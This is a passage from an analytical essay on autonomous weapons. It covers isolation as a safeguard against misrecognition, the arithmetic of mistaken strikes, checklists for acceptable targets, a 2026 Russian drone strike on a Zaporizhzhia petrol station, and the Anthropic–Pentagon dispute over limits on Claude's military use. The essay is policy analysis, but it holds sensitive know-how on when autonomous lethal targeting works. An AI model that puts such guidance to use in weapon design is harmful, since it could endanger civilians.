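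Now suppose the desert looks so unlike the training data that the error rate there is ten times higher. The drone makes two mistaken strikes in 100 missions and endangers two people, still far fewer than in the town. Isolation therefore protects people even when recognition fails badly. Confidence thresholds and most novelty detectors offer less protection because they depend on the same network that has failed.

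Isolation reduces the number of mistakes, but most strikes can still be mistakes if there are few real targets. Suppose each area holds ten civilian objects, 1,000 missions produce about ten mistaken strikes, and the drone finds 80 per cent of any tanks present. If reports of a tank are right nine times in ten, the drone makes 720 correct strikes, and about 1.4 per cent of all its strikes are mistakes. If the reports are right one time in ten, it makes 80 correct strikes, and about 11 per cent of all its strikes are mistakes. A commander therefore needs recent evidence that a target is present, as well as evidence that civilians are absent.

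### Conditions a commander can check

The target should be military by nature, like a tank or a missile launcher, and not just something soldiers are using. Its signature should be one that civilian objects don't share and the enemy can't easily change. An army lorry is a poor candidate because it looks much like a civilian lorry and may be carrying villagers.

There must be no civilians, and no objects that the software could confuse with the target, anywhere the weapon may search or its blast and fragments may reach. The same should apply along the flight path, because a drone can crash before it arrives.

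Limits on duration and area should be set together, because people move. Suppose a drone searches a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres, and its fragments can injure people 200 metres away. An area of about 15 square kilometres must then be empty. If nobody is watching, that area can be relied on to stay empty for 30 minutes only if nobody outside is close enough to reach it in that time. A person on foot can cover 2.5 kilometres in 30 minutes, so about 70 square kilometres must be empty at the start. A car at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 30 kilometres, which raises the figure to about 3,300 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg. On a five-minute mission, the car could cover only 5 kilometres, and the figure would be about 160 square kilometres. Isolation near a road therefore requires either a very short mission or somebody watching the road.

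The weapon also needs a way to abort if civilians enter the area. In an earlier example, civilians had a 5 per cent chance of arriving during a 30-minute mission. If a second drone spots 80 per cent of arrivals and the order to abort gets through 70 per cent of the time, the chance that civilians arrive and the attack continues falls to 2.2 per cent. But one jammer may cut both drones' links, so the ability to abort cannot replace a short time limit.

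### Eight uses compared

| Use | What favours it | Most threatening novelty | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Distinctive speed and course, seconds to act | New class: drones that fly like light aircraft | Acceptable if the crew tracks friendly and civil aircraft |
| Anti-radar weapons | Distinctive signal | New meaning: a military radar that guides airliners | Plausible against listed signals in a checked area |
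| Undersea and open-ocean targets | Few civilians, especially underwater | New class: unfamiliar civilian vessels | Plausible underwater; on the surface, only for large warships |
| Armour in empty terrain | Military by nature | New appearance: snow, netting, damage | Plausible for short missions in small areas |
| Fixed military sites | Known location | New meaning: a building that has changed use | Acceptable if a human picks each site from current records |
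| Objects with civilian uses | Often easy to recognise | New meaning: military use that has started or stopped | A human must decide on each one |
| Vehicles in towns | Very little | All three kinds | Not acceptable |
| People | Very little | New meaning: surrender or injury | Not acceptable |

**Missile defence** meets the conditions best. An incoming missile has no crew, hardly anything else flies like it, and the defenders may die if their system waits. The main risk is shooting down an aircraft by mistake, as the Patriot accidents showed. Cheap attack drones increase that risk because some fly about as fast as a light aircraft, so speed alone no longer distinguishes weapons from planes.

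The Israeli drone Harpy homes in on radar signals, so snow and camouflage netting make little difference to it. But the signal doesn't show what surrounds the antenna, and a crew can park a mobile radar beside a block of flats. Some air surveillance radars also guide airliners, and destroying one could endanger passengers far outside any area the commander had checked. An enemy can also change a radar's signals with new software. The safest target list would include only radars that aim missiles, since these have no civilian use.

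Civilian submarines are rare, so a weapon that listens for submarines has few civilian objects to confuse with them. During the Cold War, the US Navy deployed Captor, a moored mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine and was designed to ignore surface ships. It is harder to tell whose submarine it is. A neutral country's submarine is a military object with no civilians nearby, but attacking it would normally be unlawful and could start another war. A commander therefore has to know which navies are in the area, as well as whether any civilians are there. Surface waters have many fishing boats and merchant ships, and some crews turn off the transponders that broadcast their position. A destroyer is easier to tell from a trawler than a small patrol boat is.

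When armour in empty terrain looks unfamiliar, the software mostly misses it, which harms the attacking army more than civilians. Telling whose tank it is is a bigger problem. Russia and Ukraine both use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so software trained to find a T-72 will find both sides' tanks. The area therefore has to be free of friendly forces as well as civilians.

A remote runway or ammunition depot doesn't move, so a person can select it before launch. The weapon then only has to reach that target, which is safer than having it search for depots itself. As the strike on the school in Minab showed, planners still have to check each building separately, shortly before the strike, because its use may have changed.

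Whether a bridge, power station or petrol station is a lawful target depends on how an army is using it at the time, so a person has to decide each case. Vehicles in towns present the same problem, along with crowds and clutter. An operator can still select a particular tank in a street and have a drone home in on it, but the drone should not search the street for targets on its own.

People have no stable military signature. Uniforms vary, some fighters wear none, and anyone can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering. Using a weapon in an isolated area also protects civilians less when it targets people than when it targets objects, because a strike on a shed mistaken for a tank may hurt no one, but a strike on a shepherd mistaken for a soldier hits a civilian.

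### When an empty place is not empty

The assumption that an area is isolated can be wrong from the start. In December 1988, during a peacetime exercise with no enemy trying to deceive anyone, an American fighter fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile with a dummy warhead on a test range near Hawaii. The navy had warned shipping, but the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* had left port before receiving the warning and strayed into the range. The missile locked on to the ship instead of its intended target and killed a member of the crew.

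Searching an area beforehand reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody is in the area, and a search finds 90 per cent of the people who are there. If the search finds nobody, the chance that somebody is there falls to about 1 per cent. A second search with the same camera may add little, because a shepherd asleep under a tree is hidden both times. Past patterns of activity can also mislead planners, since herds move with the seasons and fishing boats follow the fish.

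The target can change too. If bombing disables a civil radar, the authorities may use a military one to guide airliners, and its signal will be the same as before. A tank crew may climb out and surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on the island of Failaka surrendered to an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. They survived because operators were watching the drone's video and understood what the soldiers meant. A weapon without a link to an operator would need software that recognises surrender, and in an empty area there may be no troops nearby to notice it.

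### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. They killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), a same-day local report, reported at least ten injured and described it as a repeat attack on a petrol station. Three days later, a drone hit a petrol station in the city again and killed one person, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). It is unclear whether that drone was autonomous.

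The evidence of autonomy in the 6 July attack comes from a New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). According to the summary, Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from other drones of its type, the Molniya, and found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drones also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The fatal drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was not encrypted, so the specialists could view stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

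Nearly all these findings come from one side in the war, though outsiders have confirmed some of the hardware. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

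The specialists infer that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would choose its own aim point using software trained to recognise propane tanks. The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering it by radio. Operators steer some drones in Ukraine through an optical fibre instead, but neither account mentions one here. The code indicates what the software could recognise, but not whether it had recognised anything before the explosion. The drone may still have been navigating by its terrain images.

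*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The weapon's classification under the American directive is less clear. If an operator picked this particular petrol station, its tanks might count as a specific target group, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues instead that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim".

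The drone never reached the propane tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building, and it exploded close to civilians sheltering there. On these accounts, a navigation failure caused the deaths, so even a perfect classifier would not have prevented them. Better obstacle avoidance might have, but the drone would then have carried its explosives to propane tanks in a city.

Propane tanks look much alike, so the target met the condition of a stable signature, but it met almost none of the others. Petrol stations are normally civilian, people were nearby, and without a link nobody could call off the attack. A person had apparently chosen the site before launch, so keeping a human in charge of target selection would not have been enough either.

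### Where to draw the line

The ICRC's 2021 proposals resemble the conditions for isolated targets. The organisation wants to ban weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature and their use to places without civilians. It also proposes limits on duration, area and scale, and wants humans to be able to intervene.

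The two parts of this position may conflict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who supports a treaty, argues that nobody can fully predict or explain the choices of machine-learning systems in advance. If that makes a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover almost every weapon with learned recognition, including one that targets tanks in a desert. But the ICRC's test concerns a weapon's effects. If the weapon has almost nothing else to hit, a commander can predict the worst likely result without knowing how the classifier will label every unfamiliar object.

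Many campaigners fear that allowing autonomous targeting in the desert will lead to its use in towns. The same software can run in both, and outsiders can't tell from a drone's appearance what limits its crew has set. Recent events partly support this fear. Meduza reports that, until recently, the only large-scale use of machine vision by both sides in Ukraine was to finish attacks on targets that an operator had chosen. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of one supplier's limits as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

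Permissions do not always widen this way. Phalanx has defended ships since about 1980, and armies use a land version against incoming rockets and shells, not to hunt for people. The risk of wider permissions is greater for a drone that can search anywhere. States could reduce that risk by requiring limits on coordinates and flight times, which leave a record that investigators could check after a strike.

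Lena Trabucco, an international law scholar who has written on the subject with Heller, expects machines to comply with the law better than soldiers in some settings. A machine does not get frightened or tired, and it has no life to protect by firing first. This argument is strong for missile defence, where people are often too slow. It is weaker for attacking a tank in an empty desert, which a soldier with time to look can also recognise easily. The main benefit there may be less risk to the attacking soldiers, or the ability to operate through jamming.

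Ramos, the former Ranger officer, is more restrictive and accepts a larger role for machines only in uncluttered environments such as the sky. Clutter is a practical test because an officer can often judge it from a map. The test would rule out towns and most woods but arguably allow open desert. It does not cover every risk, since an otherwise empty sea would pass even with a neutral submarine in it.

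### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply

In 2026, Anthropic's attempt to set limits on the use of Claude, its general-purpose AI model, led to a public dispute with the Pentagon. The American military used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's contracts did not include fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In January, the Pentagon requested unrestricted use for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

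Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection is to using current technology, and he does not call for a permanent ban. It also hardly applies to weapons such as Phalanx, which don't depend on a model like Claude.

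In December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives conflicting accounts of the response. People familiar with the administration say Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view say the company offered to accommodate missile defence.

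Michael later said, according to SecurityWeek, that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm. In the swarm scenario, as Pirate Wires describes it, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while everyone is asleep, and only a defence system using AI and a laser could stop them. The case for autonomy is strongest in uses like these two, because the targets are machines and people could not respond in time.

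Michael rejected case-by-case exceptions because he would have had to anticipate every scenario that might need one. Like training data, a list of permitted uses does leave out unforeseen cases. But permission for any lawful use leaves each new case to the Pentagon, and a use can be lawful in principle even if the software is not reliable enough for it.

The government also argued that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. Fox News reports that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how the country fights, but that does not answer Amodei's point about reliability, and a supplier may know more than its customer about where its product fails. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain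 Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about preserving the option to do so later.

On 27 February, the defence secretary ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that can exclude a company from defence contracts. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws.

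The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and cited the defense secretary's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

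Whatever the courts decide, one supplier's refusal has a limited effect. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was on course to meet that deadline. Also in September, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a Russian group's effort to use Claude to build fully autonomous attack drones, according to *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (The Insider, 2026). The group had already used the company's coding tool to write and test software. A company can cut off users it catches, but it cannot stop them from switching to another company's model.
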